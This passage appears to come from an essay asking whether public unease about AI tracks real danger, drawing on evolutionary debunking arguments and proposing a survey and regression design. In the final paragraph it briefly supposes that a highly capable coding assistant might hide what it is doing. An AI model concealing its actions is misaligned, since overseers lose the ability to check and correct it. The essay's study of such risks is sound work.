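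Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma poses no new problem for realists, whether or not a claim such as "pain is usually bad" is true. If the claim is true, evolution has pushed people towards the truth by making them dislike pain. If it is false, people's values are badly mistaken, and a realist can accept that conclusion.

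This dispute matters for whether human origin is valuable in itself. It matters much less for danger, because danger is an ordinary fact, and misjudging it often killed people before they had children. Evolution plausibly favoured an accurate fear of snakes and heights. Anyone who wants to debunk unease about AI therefore needs a different premise, that no ancestor met an AI system, so nothing has adjusted the feeling to the risk.

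Our ancestors met liars and people who shirked their share of the work, so reactions to an insincere apology or faked effort could be fairly reliable, at least when a person uses AI to deceive others. The same history gives no reason to expect reliable feelings about which model could break into a power grid. But this debunking argument only removes one reason to believe that a system is dangerous. A system that makes people uneasy for bad reasons may still be dangerous for other reasons.

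### The study that would settle it

To find out how well unease tracks danger, researchers would have to compare public unease about each use of AI with a separate estimate of how likely that use is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. The survey of 100 uses by Eriksson and colleagues is a model for measuring the unease. The share of people who call a use risky can't serve as the risk estimate, because it measures what they believe about the use. The estimate could come from records of past incidents where these exist, and from a panel of experts where they don't.

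A comparison of how worried experts and the public are about AI in general wouldn't be enough, because it can't show whether people worry about the right uses. Nor would a simple correlation between unease and expert ratings, since people may feel uneasy about a use because they already think it is risky. The analysis should take account of that:

expert risk = *a* + (*b* × public unease about origin) + (*c* × the public's own risk rating).

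If *b* is clearly above zero, people's unease about how fake an AI system feels contains information that their explicit risk judgments leave out. If *b* is about zero, a regulator could ask people what they think is risky and ignore how fake the system feels to them. Different participants should rate unease and risk, so that one person's general dislike of AI doesn't raise both ratings.

The list of uses would have to include some that produce nothing to look at or read, such as letting an AI agent manage a company's servers or search software for security holes, because people are least likely to feel uneasy about those. The correlation between unease and harm in the invented example is only 0.16. A study of 100 uses would probably fail to detect it, and a study would need about 300 to have an 80 percent chance of doing so.

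Finally, experts should rate the danger of some of the uses twice, once for a weak AI system and once for a much more capable one, and separate groups of the public should rate their unease about each version. A weak coding assistant and a very capable one do the same job and may feel equally artificial, but only the second might be able to hide what it is doing. If the experts' ratings rose sharply for the more capable system while the public's unease stayed the same, the unease would be a response to the kind of work people give to a machine, regardless of how dangerous the machine is.
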